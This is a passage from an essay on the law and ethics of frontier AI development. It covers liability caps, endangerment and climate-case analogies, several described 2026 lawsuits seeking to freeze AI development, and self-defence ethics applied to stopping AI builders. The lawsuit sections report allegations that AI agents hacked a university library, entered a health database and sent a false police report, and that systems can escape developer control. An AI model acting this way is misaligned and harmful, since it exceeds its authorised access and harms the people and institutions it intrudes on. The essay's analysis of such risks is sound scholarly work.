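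An environmental group, a union and forty people who lived near two nuclear plants that Duke Power was building in the Carolinas sued to strike down the cap on liability for nuclear accidents. In *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that they had standing because the plants would warm two lakes and release small amounts of radiation, and the company probably couldn't finish them without the cap. Since these immediate harms were enough, the Court left open whether the risk of an accident would have been. The title of a 1978 commentary in Environmental Law Reporter, *Supreme Court Jumps Standing Hurdles to Uphold Price-Anderson Act*, suggests that the Court had been generous in granting standing.

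If Congress capped AI companies' liability, someone living beside a data centre might be able to challenge the law in the same way, by complaining about noise or water use. She would have to show that the data centre depended on the cap.

The neighbours of Duke Power's plants were allowed to sue but lost. The trial judge had thought the $560 million liability cap bore no rational relation to the possible losses. The Supreme Court accepted that any figure would be somewhat arbitrary, but said Congress could choose one to encourage a new industry. It reasoned that an accident exceeding the cap was extremely unlikely, and that Congress had promised to take whatever action was necessary if one happened. It added that a guaranteed fund could be better for victims than an unlimited claim against a bankrupt company. The Court also addressed the worry that the cap would make operators careless, saying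 they still had to pass a rigorous licensing process and would suffer heavy losses themselves in an accident.

Very little of this reasoning would support a liability cap for the company in case A. A 1% chance of extinction isn't extremely remote by nuclear standards, Congress couldn't help anyone afterwards, and no regulator has examined the model. Courts might still uphold such a cap because they defer to Congress on economic policy. But *Duke Power* is a much better precedent for licensing and compulsory insurance together than for a cap alone.

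Weil has proposed insurance of this kind for AI, with requirements that become stricter as a model's dangerous capabilities grow (Harvard College, 2026). This could work well for accidents that cost billions. Its main effect on extinction risk would come from insurers refusing to cover models they thought too dangerous.

### Criminal endangerment

A man who points a revolver at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger has committed a crime even if the chamber is empty. Under the Model Penal Code, which many American states have used as a template, a person is guilty of reckless endangerment if she recklessly does something that may put another person in danger of death or serious injury, even if nobody is hurt. She acts recklessly if she consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and doing so is a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave.

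A prosecutor could easily show that the executives in case A knew about the risk, because their company had estimated it, but would find it harder to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the risk was unjustifiable. The defence would say that the model might cure diseases, that rivals were building similar ones and that the law allowed the work. The jury would have to decide most of the moral questions about case A with little guidance from earlier cases. Prosecutors may prefer clearer targets, such as a company that lied to regulators about a dangerous test. Reckless endangerment is also only a misdemeanour under the Code, which seems a weak penalty for 80 million expected deaths.

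### Climate cases

Climate change is the closest thing courts have seen to a danger that many parties create and everyone shares. In *Urgenda*, a Dutch environmental foundation argued that the government was doing too little to protect residents from it. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands agreed in December 2019 and upheld an order to cut greenhouse emissions to at least 25% below 1990 levels by the end of 2020. It based its ruling on the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights, which it held cover dangers that may be decades away.

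The Dutch government had pointed out that its country produced only a tiny share of the world's emissions. The court answered that each country must do its part, because otherwise every country could make the same excuse. That answer is also a challenge to AI companies that say "someone else would build it", although the ruling was about a government's duties to its residents, not a company's.

In *KlimaSeniorinnen* (2024), an association of older Swiss women won a similar case at the European Court of Human Rights. The court found that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life by failing to set adequate climate rules, but left the choice of remedy to Switzerland. It rejected the claims of four individual women because they hadn't shown that climate change affected them severely enough, but it allowed the association to sue on its members' behalf. Letting associations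 sue is sensible when a danger threatens everyone, because otherwise the most widely shared harms would be the hardest to challenge.

American courts have been much less receptive. In *Juliana v. United States*, 21 young people asked for a court order requiring the federal government to plan an end to fossil-fuel emissions. In 2020, two of three appeal judges accepted that climate change was injuring some of the plaintiffs and that government policy had contributed, but dismissed the case because they concluded that a court couldn't design and supervise such a plan. The third judge dissented, comparing the government to one that shuts down its only defences as an asteroid approaches.

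Later plaintiffs have failed in much the same way. Adler's *Ninth Circuit Dismisses Kids Climate Case Against Discounting in Cost-Benefit Analysis* describes a suit by 18 minors who argued that officials discriminated against the young by giving future harms less weight. The judges found that the minors met none of the three conditions for standing. Environmental Law Reporter's *Lighthiser v. Trump* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the same appeals court upheld the dismissal of a challenge by 22 young people to three of President Trump's energy orders. The plaintiffs argued that their case differed from *Juliana*, but none of the three judges agreed, according to *Ninth Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Lighthiser v. Trump Kids Climate Suit*.

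The main problem in *Juliana* would be less serious in a suit against an AI company, because ordering one company not to train one model is far simpler than reorganising a country's energy supply. The company might argue that the order would be pointless because its rivals would carry on, but the Supreme Court held in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) that a remedy can be worthwhile even if it only reduces a danger. In case A, the order would remove one percentage point of risk.

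It is less clear whether a small chance of a shared catastrophe counts as an injury. In 2006 a federal appeals court in Washington let an environmental group sue over a one-in-200,000 lifetime risk of skin cancer, because two to four of its nearly half a million members would probably develop the disease. Each person's extra risk in case A is 2,000 times greater, but the court's reasoning doesn't carry over, because there is a 99% chance that the added risk harms nobody. Judges who followed it strictly would protect people from rare cancers but not from extinction, the same odd result that ex post contractualism produces. Plaintiffs can also go to state courts, which don't have to apply federal standing rules and are sometimes more lenient.

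### Do governments already have a duty to act?

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already obliges governments to regulate AI's extinction risk. They rely on the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law. It holds that scientific uncertainty does not excuse delay in preventing a harm that may be serious and irreversible. They also rely on the right to life, which requires governments to protect people from threats as well as not to kill them. Together, these would give each government a duty to act against the threat from AI before anyone has proved how large it is.

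The argument from the right to life is fairly strong. The UN Human Rights Committee has said that governments must protect people against foreseeable threats to life, including threats from private companies. In *Urgenda*, the Dutch Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to climate change, a danger that was still developing.

The precautionary principle is less secure. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers debate exactly what it requires, and lawyers also disagree about whether it binds countries that haven't agreed to it. Druzin and colleagues say experts generally agree that the risk is above zero, but a duty that applied to every risk above zero would have covered the collider too. The principle can also count against a halt, since a patient who dies waiting for a cure suffers serious and irreversible harm.

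Even if governments have this duty, they could have many ways to meet it. Licensing, strict safety standards or support for a treaty like the one in case B might each be enough. Switzerland kept similar freedom to choose its measures after losing *KlimaSeniorinnen*.

Enforcing the duty would be hardest in the United States, where most of the leading companies are. Sancho and Wagner cited a European statement of the precautionary principle, and Judge Gillmor rejected that part of their case at the hearing because the statement had never become American law. A claim might do better in Britain, which is a party to the European Convention on Human Rights and home to Google DeepMind.

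## The 2026 lawsuits that seek to stop frontier AI development

Between late September and mid-November 2026, plaintiffs asked courts in ten American states to stop or restrict the development of advanced AI. Florida went first, eight other states followed in October, and four nonprofit groups sued five companies in California on 12 November. News outlets had reported no ruling on these requests by 26 November, so the plaintiffs' claims about the companies are still allegations.

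### The California complaint

The four groups are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the consumer organisation Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online, and the Alliance for Secure AI. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, they accuse Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division of breaking a California statute on business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices they call unlawful:

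1. recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable AI systems;
2. developing AGI or superintelligence;
3. deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
4. deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
5. deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The first two claims are the boldest, because they would make it unlawful for a company to build a system it never releases. The fourth is the easiest to defend, since breaking into computers is already a crime. The plaintiffs allege that AI agents tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. But a judge could accept these allegations and still let the companies build AGI, because a company might be able to stop the hacking by testing its models more securely.

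*AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs want each company immediately banned from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model. *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* (Tom's Guide) points out that people could still use today's chatbots. The order would forbid five companies from doing what the company does in case A.

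The order would also freeze each company at its present level, so whichever was ahead in November would keep its lead. Companies outside the lawsuit, including all the Chinese ones, could carry on. "More capable" is also hard to apply to a model that is better at chemistry but worse at writing code, and judges can't easily punish a company for breaking an order unless it is clear what the order forbids.

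### The executives' own words

Much of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from the people they are suing. They quote Amodei's 25% estimate, Musk's warning of "civilization destruction", a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity", and Altman's 2015 remark that "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world". The mildest quotation is from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, who acknowledged only "many important concerns".

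Courts generally let a plaintiff use a defendant's own statements against it. The AI companies' own statements are good evidence that they knew of the danger, which can matter a lot in a nuisance case. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint manufacturers liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was hazardous.

The statements by Altman and Amodei are weaker evidence that the danger is real. Altman made his remark before OpenAI existed, and he may have been joking, since he followed it by saying that there would be great companies in the meantime. Amodei's figure includes outcomes short of extinction. The plaintiffs write that the defendants "are not wrong", but will probably need expert witnesses to prove it. Suing on this basis isn't new. Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices* describes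 a 2023 class action that quoted the same remark by Altman and asked for a temporary freeze on OpenAI's products.

The plaintiffs also cite the amended share-offering document that Anthropic filed on 10 November. They paraphrase Anthropic as writing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover what the company called "the scale of harm that could result from a catastrophic AI-related incident".

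This passage could help them more than another forecast would, because it helps show that money would be an inadequate remedy. A company that doubts whether all the world's insurers could cover an accident can hardly promise to pay for it. The passage also supports the moral objection that nobody could compensate the victims. But it concerns the size of a loss, not its probability, and a "catastrophic" incident could be far smaller than extinction. Insurers also commonly refuse to cover wars, and their refusal isn't treated as evidence that a war is about to start.

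### Borrowing other laws

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice", and it applies beyond disputes between competitors. Because it covers "unlawful" practices, a plaintiff can use it to sue over a breach of almost any other law. Lawyers call this borrowing. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), the California Supreme Court let a private company sue shops for selling cigarettes to children, although the criminal law against those sales gave private parties no right to sue.

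"Unfair" practices can include conduct that no specific law forbids. California courts disagree about how to identify them in consumer cases. Some weigh a practice's harm against its usefulness, and others ask whether it goes against a policy the legislature has adopted. According to Athrappully, the nonprofits rely on three state policies: promoting the safe development of frontier AI, preventing businesses from creating public nuisances, and protecting computers from unauthorised access. They also cite a California law that stops an AI developer from arguing in its defence that its AI caused the harm autonomously.

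Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the plaintiffs support their nuisance theory by pointing to incidents that have already happened and to the potential for worse ones. Whether the companies' conduct is an unreasonable interference depends partly on how useful that conduct is, so the judge would face much the same question as someone applying the expected-value test to case A.

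An ordinary tort suit would be harder to use for this purpose, because a person who sues for negligence normally must have been injured. The Unfair Competition Law lets a judge forbid a practice that a company only "proposes" to engage in. A suit that borrows nuisance law under this statute may also avoid the special-injury rule that would probably stop the farmer from suing. A judge decides the case without a jury. Private plaintiffs cannot claim damages under the statute, but this matters little to groups that want the companies to stop.

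### Florida's motion

Florida's case began as a complaint about ChatGPT. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026 for deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, as PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports. He alleged, among other things, that the company had hidden ChatGPT's dangers from the public. He sued after prosecutors read conversations between the chatbot and the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in 2025. OpenAI denies responsibility for the shooting.

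On 28 September Uthmeier asked the court for a temporary injunction. According to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, it would forbid OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent safeguards and approval. It would also keep ChatGPT away from children in Florida and stop OpenAI from making misleading claims about ChatGPT's safety or using features that prolong conversations. Only the request about development would directly affect people who never use ChatGPT.

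Uthmeier argues that OpenAI has already agreed with him. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* quotes him calling this "a rare request for an injunction where the Defendants themselves have publicly endorsed it". He also says the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast", as Ulysses has his crew do in the *Odyssey* so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Uthmeier challenged Altman to join the request if Altman had meant what he said about slowing down.

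OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had already paused training its most capable models and would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. He said OpenAI wanted to work with states on policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company".

That is a reasonable answer to the claim that OpenAI endorsed the injunction, because someone who supports a slowdown for everyone hasn't asked to stop alone. But Altman's statements make it harder for OpenAI to argue that a slowdown would be disastrous. The pause may help OpenAI in court, because the company can say there is no emergency. Florida can answer that a company that paused voluntarily can restart whenever it likes.

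OpenAI also can't simply arrange an industry-wide pause with its competitors. Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, alleging that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow down. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the subscribers object only to rivals slowing down together, not to a company slowing down by itself. In late October the two sides were still arguing over whether SpaceXAI could leave the case and go to arbitration, according to *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026).

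If these subscribers are right, each company can lawfully stop alone, which the companies say would be futile, but they can't lawfully agree to stop together. A court order against all five would largely avoid this problem, because a company that obeys a judge isn't making a private deal. In this respect, the California suit addresses OpenAI's complaint about Florida's motion.

### The eight states

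In October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in its own courts. The states accuse OpenAI of deceiving consumers about ChatGPT's safety and creating a public nuisance, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. Most of the allegations concern harm to users, such as dangerous medical advice and encouragement of suicide. But the states also want to bar OpenAI from building self-improving models until it proves that such systems are aligned with human values.

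Idaho makes the strongest allegation. Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI* quotes it as alleging "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse." OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT, and that it was reviewing misaligned models and had found nothing close to July's attack on Hugging Face.

The limit on self-improving models is narrower than a ban on all development, but it could be just as strict in practice. Nobody knows how to prove that a highly capable model is aligned, so an order requiring that proof from OpenAI might last indefinitely. The states would also need to define self-improvement. If the definition covers any code a model writes that engineers use to build its successor, the order could forbid much ordinary programming.

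| | California nonprofits | Florida | Eight states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | Five companies | OpenAI and Altman | OpenAI |
| Limit they want on development | No model more capable than the company's current best | No new model without independent safeguards and approval | No self-improving model unless OpenAI shows that it is aligned |
| Main claims | Unfair competition, borrowing nuisance and other laws | Deception, negligence, strict liability, nuisance | Deception and nuisance |
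| What they must prove | That they lost money or property through an unlawful or unfair practice, and that only a freeze would stop it | For a temporary order: a strong case, irreparable harm that money can't repair, and a benefit to the public | That OpenAI deceived or endangered residents, and that the limit is a suitable remedy |

The last condition is a problem for all nine states. If OpenAI deceived people about ChatGPT's safety, the obvious remedy is to make it tell the truth, and if the chatbot endangers teenagers, a judge can order changes to it. Neither claim is much of a reason to control models that OpenAI hasn't built yet, so the limits on development depend mainly on the nuisance claims and the hacking by AI agents.

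### Standing and speculative harm

The defendants will probably challenge the nonprofits' standing. Since 2004, a private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law has had to show that it lost money or property because of the practice it is suing over. The groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

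That might be enough in California. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that an organisation can sue if it spent staff time responding to a practice that threatened its existing mission, as long as that time wasn't spent on the lawsuit itself. Federal courts are stricter. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that a group can't "spend its way into standing", which is a good reason for the nonprofits to stay in state court. Oddly, under California's rule the farmer who has never used a computer can't sue over the danger to his life, because he hasn't lost any money, even though a charity can sue over its employees' working hours.

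States don't have this difficulty, since their attorneys general can sue on the public's behalf. WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026) reports that OpenAI moved Florida's June case to federal court, arguing that it raised federal questions, and that Florida asked the judge to send it back. By September Florida was filing in state court.

The companies can also argue that the harm is speculative, as the American government did when Sancho and Wagner sued over the Large Hadron Collider. California's rules on temporary orders help the nonprofits because judges use a sliding scale. A plaintiff who would suffer very great harm without an order can get one with a weaker legal case, provided she has some chance of winning. If a judge believed that the companies were each adding one percentage point of extinction risk, as in case A, the balance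 of harm would overwhelmingly favour the plaintiffs, but persuading a judge of that would be hard. The hacking is much better documented than the extinction risk, but it supports only a narrow order.

OpenAI has used other defences in lawsuits by victims of the Florida State shooting and their families. It argues that ChatGPT isn't a product and that the company isn't liable when criminals use factual information from a chatbot (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). If judges accept the first argument, Florida's strict liability claim would probably fail, because product liability covers only products. The second argument is less useful against claims about AI agents that broke into computers without any criminal's help.

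### Free speech and federal law

AI companies have already challenged state regulation by invoking the constitutional right to free speech. Musk's company xAI challenged a California law that makes developers publish a summary of their training data. A federal judge refused to block the law, and xAI appealed, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026). xAI has also sued over Colorado's law on AI bias. AI companies might now argue that models produce speech and that a ban on future models would silence it in advance, which American courts rarely permit.

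American appeals courts have held that computer code can be speech, but they allow more regulation of what code does than of what it expresses. A model that hacks hospitals therefore isn't protected just because it also produces text. Judges have occasionally restrained even pure speech to prevent a catastrophe. In 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine from printing an article about hydrogen bombs, reasoning that a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, which made the injunction pointless. A freeze on five companies would be pointless for the same reason if another company soon built the same model.

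The companies may add that AI is a matter for the federal government. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* reports that President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of different rules in every state. But an executive order can't override state law by itself. Congress could, though Democrats who want more regulation won control of it in November.

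A related objection, that a judge in Florida or San Francisco shouldn't control research all over the country, is weaker than it sounds. In 2023 the US Supreme Court upheld a California law that in effect required farmers in other states to house their pigs in certain ways if they wanted to sell pork in California. A ban on development would go further, because it would apply even to models that a company never sold in the state.

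### Who should decide

A judge may also conclude that the decision belongs to elected politicians. Two federal appeals judges did so on energy policy in *Juliana*, and California courts sometimes decline unfair-competition cases that would require them to set complex economic policy. Robert Weissman, Public Citizen's co-president, says his group is only asking the court to "apply existing law". That fairly describes the hacking claim, but it is harder to accept for the claim that developing AGI is unlawful, because no legislature has said so.

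In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the California Supreme Court held that judges can't condemn a practice as unfair if the legislature has permitted it, but that failing to forbid a practice isn't the same as permitting it. The companies will probably argue that California permitted their work when it passed SB 53, its law on safety plans and incident reports. If the plaintiffs dispute this, a court will have to decide whether regulating an activity amounts to authorising it. Anyone who thinks the law supplies the public's consent must answer the same question.

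The companies' best argument against a temporary freeze may be that it would harm the public interest. Patients might wait longer for cures, and investors could lose enormous sums. The Florida Attorney General's own *Complaint* (2026) states that AI accounts for over a third of the value of the American stock market.

The nonprofits also face a bond requirement that the states may avoid. A California judge who grants a private plaintiff a temporary injunction normally has to require a bond to cover the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. If a freeze cost the five companies $1 billion a month and the trial was two years away, the bond might have to cover $24 billion, which no charity could raise. The nonprofits would have to insure the companies against those losses, even though the companies may operate without enough insurance to cover a catastrophe.

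### What a win would mean for consent

None of the plaintiffs has to prove that the public didn't agree to the risk, so they could win every case without a judge deciding premise 2 of the parity argument. But if the nonprofits won a final ruling that developing AGI is unlawful, the companies could no longer say that the law allows it. The company in case A would then lose its only outside support, which is that the law permits the training.

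A narrower victory would matter much less. If a judge ruled only that the companies must stop their agents from hacking, a company with secure test conditions could lawfully keep building AGI. A temporary order would show only that the plaintiffs had a good enough case to justify a pause.

If the plaintiffs lose, that won't show that the public consented. A judge who dismisses the case for lack of standing hasn't approved the risk, just as Judge Gillmor dismissed the collider case without deciding whether the collider was safe. The companies would gain most from a ruling that California's legislature had considered the danger and clearly permitted their work. Such a ruling would be some evidence of collective authorisation, though only by Californians.

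The plaintiffs present the suit partly as a way to give people a say. Phil Aroneanu, who founded the Irreplaceable Education Fund, wants a freeze until "the American people have a say and a stake" in AI's future, according to Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit*. The freeze would give Congress time to act, but it wouldn't by itself let the public decide. Florida's plan would have an independent third party approve new models, and the eight states' plan would require OpenAI to show that its models were aligned. Either plan might make people safer, but neither would let them accept or refuse the risk themselves.

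An injunction would also affect patients who wanted AGI sooner and never agreed to wait, so premise 4 is true of a court order as well as the treaty in case B. Unlike the firm in case C, a judge has legal authority, hears both sides and gives reasons, and a higher court can reverse her. But her authority is local. San Francisco's voters can remove their judges at elections, but the city has only about one ten-thousandth of the world's population. Even the nine states suing OpenAI have only about 47 million people between them, roughly 0.6% of everyone alive.

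## Deciding whether the builders' conduct lowers the bar for stopping them

The nonprofits in California are asking a judge to stop the builders. Suppose the judge refuses, and that building AGI does wrong everyone it endangers. The strong conclusion of the parity argument is that people then need less justification for acting against the builders than for acting against a company that endangered nobody. The best place to look for support for this claim is the ethics of self-defence, which deals with what a person may do to someone who wrongly threatens her.

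### How people lose protection against harm

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) gives the example of Attacker, who is trying to kill Victim out of jealousy. Victim can save himself only by killing Attacker with a grenade, and nearly everyone except strict pacifists thinks he may. By contrast, someone who turns a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one workman infringes the workman's right to life. She may do so only because so much is at stake, and she probably owes his family compensation. Attacker has no such right in the circumstances, so philosophers say that he is liable to the harm. Killing him needn't save more lives than it takes, and he has no grounds for complaining or fighting back.

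Philosophers disagree about what makes a person liable to defensive force. On the strictest view, she must be blameworthy. Thomson thought it was enough that she would otherwise violate the victim's right not to be killed, even if the wind had blown her down a well on top of him. McMahan takes a position in between, that she must be morally responsible for an unjust threat, which roughly means that she is sane, in control of her actions and aware that they are dangerous. His most disputed example is a careful driver whose well-maintained car goes out of control. She knew that driving was risky and chose to drive, so if either she or a pedestrian has to die, he thinks it is fairer that she does.

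The directors in case A meet McMahan's conditions much more clearly than this driver, because they have estimated the danger themselves. An executive who had good reason to trust a sceptic like LeCun would be closer to the driver. Bazargan (2016), in *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, calls people like this minimally responsible threateners, a group that also includes those who act under duress. Several philosophers think a person with a partial excuse is liable to less harm than someone with none.

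Jonathan Quong denies that the driver is liable at all. He argues that careful driving benefits people enough to justify its risks, so nobody has a right that others refrain from it. A builder could make the same argument about building AGI, but it works only if the practice is justified overall, and the practice isn't justified if it wrongs everyone.

A bigger difficulty in applying any of these views to AGI is that the threat may not be real. In the philosophers' examples the car is going to hit the pedestrian, but in case A there is a 99% chance that the extra risk comes to nothing. McMahan's view seems to imply that the directors aren't liable if the model is in fact harmless, though nobody can know beforehand whether it is. One case suggests that defensive force doesn't require certainty that its target is a threat. Five riflemen are about to execute a prisoner unjustly, but only one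 of them has real bullets, and none of them knows which. Most people would let the prisoner shoot any of the five if that was the only way to escape. Unlike the riflemen, though, who are all trying to kill the prisoner, the directors aren't trying to kill anyone.

A better comparison is a driver who has a 1% chance of hitting a pedestrian. The pedestrian isn't permitted to blow up her car, but a policeman may take away her keys. The less likely the harm a person threatens, the less harm she should be liable to. The company endangers eight billion people, so it may be liable to much more than the driver is, such as the loss of its whole business. Even so, its directors are liable to far less than Attacker is.

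### Staff, suppliers and customers

About 26,000 people work at the three largest companies in the race, and many more supply or pay those companies. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a man holds his victim down in a bath while 110 helpers each pour in a litre of water for a $20 reward. A hundred litres are enough to drown the victim, so no single helper makes a difference. Even so, it is plausible that the victim may kill one of them if he can't escape any other way.

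This reasoning doesn't extend to an engineer at an AI company, or to a subscriber. The helpers know they are taking part in a murder, while most engineers think their work will probably benefit people. Harming one helper also frees the victim, whereas harming an engineer wouldn't free anyone from the risk of AGI. Some philosophers would also exempt anyone whose contribution is tiny, though others doubt that contributions come in degrees. Whoever is right, a theory under which millions of people might be liable can't serve as a licence to harm them.

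### The conditions on defence

Defence against a liable person must still be proportionate and necessary. Suppose Angela is about to slap Victoria, who can stop her only with a flamethrower. Victoria has to accept the slap, because burning Angela would be disproportionate. And if Victim could stop Attacker by breaking his arm, Victim is not permitted to kill him, because killing him would be unnecessary.

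Whether a harm is necessary depends partly on how likely each option is to succeed. If killing Attacker has a 90% chance of saving Victim, it is probably permissible when breaking his arm has only a 10% chance, but probably not when breaking his arm has a 70% chance. So people can have a duty to try the milder option even when the harsher one is more likely to work. This matters when someone says that a treaty is less likely to work than a pivotal act.

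The defender needs good evidence as well. A homeowner who has just heard that a murderer is on the loose aims her shotgun at the murderer's innocent twin, who has come to borrow a phone. She isn't to blame for the mistake, but on McMahan's view she now poses an unjust threat, and the twin may defend himself. Anyone who attacked an AI company because of a mistaken forecast would be in her position, probably with weaker evidence.

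Finally, a defender can't usually satisfy the necessity condition by getting rid of milder options. If Victim destroys his own Taser and then says he has no choice but to shoot, most people will object that he did have a choice. The firm in case C faces the same objection if it spent years lobbying against regulation, or if it withheld evidence that would have persuaded a government to act.

A person can meet one of these conditions but not another. Quong warns against confusing liability with permissibility. Inflicting a harm on someone who is liable to it may still be wrong, for example because doing so would also kill the people next door.

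### The people next door

In *The Limits of Self-Defense*, McMahan considers a victim who can save himself by breaking his attacker's arm or by doing something that would injure a bystander less badly. He thinks the victim should break the attacker's arm, even though that causes more harm, because the attacker has made himself liable to it and the bystander hasn't. Philosophers therefore apply two tests of proportionality. The narrow test compares the harm to the wrongdoer with what he is liable to. The wide test is whether the good achieved is large enough to override the rights of people who aren't liable to anything, and it is much harder to pass.

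The builders' wrongdoing doesn't weaken other people's complaints about being put at risk, and this is the main limit on what it can justify. Wrecking a rival company's computers might pass the narrow test. But the attack in case C also exposes everyone to a new 3% risk of catastrophe, and nearly all of them have threatened no one.

The attack barely lowers the total risk, from 10% to about 9.8%, because the firm's own 3% risk nearly cancels the fall in the average race risk from 10% to 7%. In expectation, the attack saves about 257 million people from the race and kills 240 million, or 1.07 saved for each one killed. Turning the trolley saves five people for each one killed. Nobody knows exactly what ratio the wide test requires, but most philosophers who accept it want one much higher than 1.07. To reach five to one, the firm would have to cut its own risk to about 0.6%, or to about 1.2%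 if it were certain to disable its rivals.

The result depends on several numbers, and the table shows how changing them affects it. Unless a row gives a different value, the attack works half the time and carries a 3% risk of its own.

| Assumption | Total risk without the attack | Total risk with it | Expected lives saved for each one risked |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in case C | 10% | 9.8% | 1.1 |
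| The attack is certain to work | 10% | 6.9% | 2.0 |
| The attack's own risk is 1% | 10% | 7.9% | 3.1 |
| A failed attack makes rivals rush, raising the race risk to 12% | 10% | 10.8% | 0.7 |
| The race risk is 1%, and success cuts it to 0.4% | 1% | 3.7% | 0.1 |
| The race risk is 95%, and success cuts it to 38% | 95% | 68% | 10.2 |
| The same, but the attack's own risk is 50% | 95% | 83% | 1.2 |

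Nobody could know these numbers well enough to act on them. The gain in case C is 0.2 percentage points, and it would disappear if the race risk were 9.5%. Published estimates of that risk run from well below 1% to above 99%. The firm can't run repeated trials to find out how often its attack works. It also has a strong motive to underestimate the risk from its own AI, which is the risk that matters most to everybody else.

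If the race is almost certain to kill everyone, a 3% risk seems worth taking for a good chance of stopping it, and the attack easily passes the wide test. But most people who expect the race to end that badly think nobody knows how to control very powerful AI, and the firm would be using very powerful AI to carry out its attack. Someone who believes both that the race risk is 95% and that the firm's own risk is 3% has to explain how this firm solved a problem the others haven't solved. If the firm hasn't solved it, the last row is closer to the truth.

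Several firms might also be able to act. Suppose there are ten, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that an attack would make people safer. The chance that at least one attacks by mistake is 65%. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act for all of them, the one with the most optimistic estimate is the most likely to act, and that estimate is likely to be wrong.

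The firm would presumably reply that it is defending the farmer, and that the attack leaves him slightly safer. But we normally let people refuse protection that puts them in danger. The firm didn't ask the farmer, and neither did the company in case A.

### Resigning and warning the public

Coxon's resignation didn't need this justification, because he only withheld his own work. The builders' wrongdoing matters more for an employee who has promised to keep secrets. A confidentiality agreement protects a company's legitimate interests, and a company that wrongs the public can hardly complain if an employee tells regulators about a failed safety test. The harm from that disclosure falls on the wrongdoer and is small compared with the danger. Publishing the design of a dangerous model would be different, because it would enable strangers to build the model.

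In July 2026 employees of the leading companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to control the pace of automated AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reproduces the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. By one tally on the day of publication, about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed.

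The Decoder points out that the letter calls only for the ability to brake, not for a stop or a pause. The signatories disagree about whether to use that ability. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thinks the world may soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while one of his colleagues signed after explaining that he is "not in favor of stopping".

Nate Soares complains that the letter plays down the danger by saying only that a good outcome "is not guaranteed". He says experts disagree over whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%, and that a bridge whose engineers disagreed like this would be closed at once. Mowshowitz agrees that the letter's wording is too soft but thinks fewer people would have signed a stronger version. Axios reports that OpenAI helped to shape the language, which may also matter because a company has an obvious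 interest in how people describe the risk it creates.

Even so, the letter is useful evidence about necessity. If the people building AGI say that governments could slow them all down together, and ask them to, then a firm can't claim that nobody would cooperate with a lawful plan. The letter also places no burden on bystanders. But it does little to excuse the signatories who keep building in the meantime, because they have only asked others to stop them and haven't stopped themselves.

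### Civil disobedience

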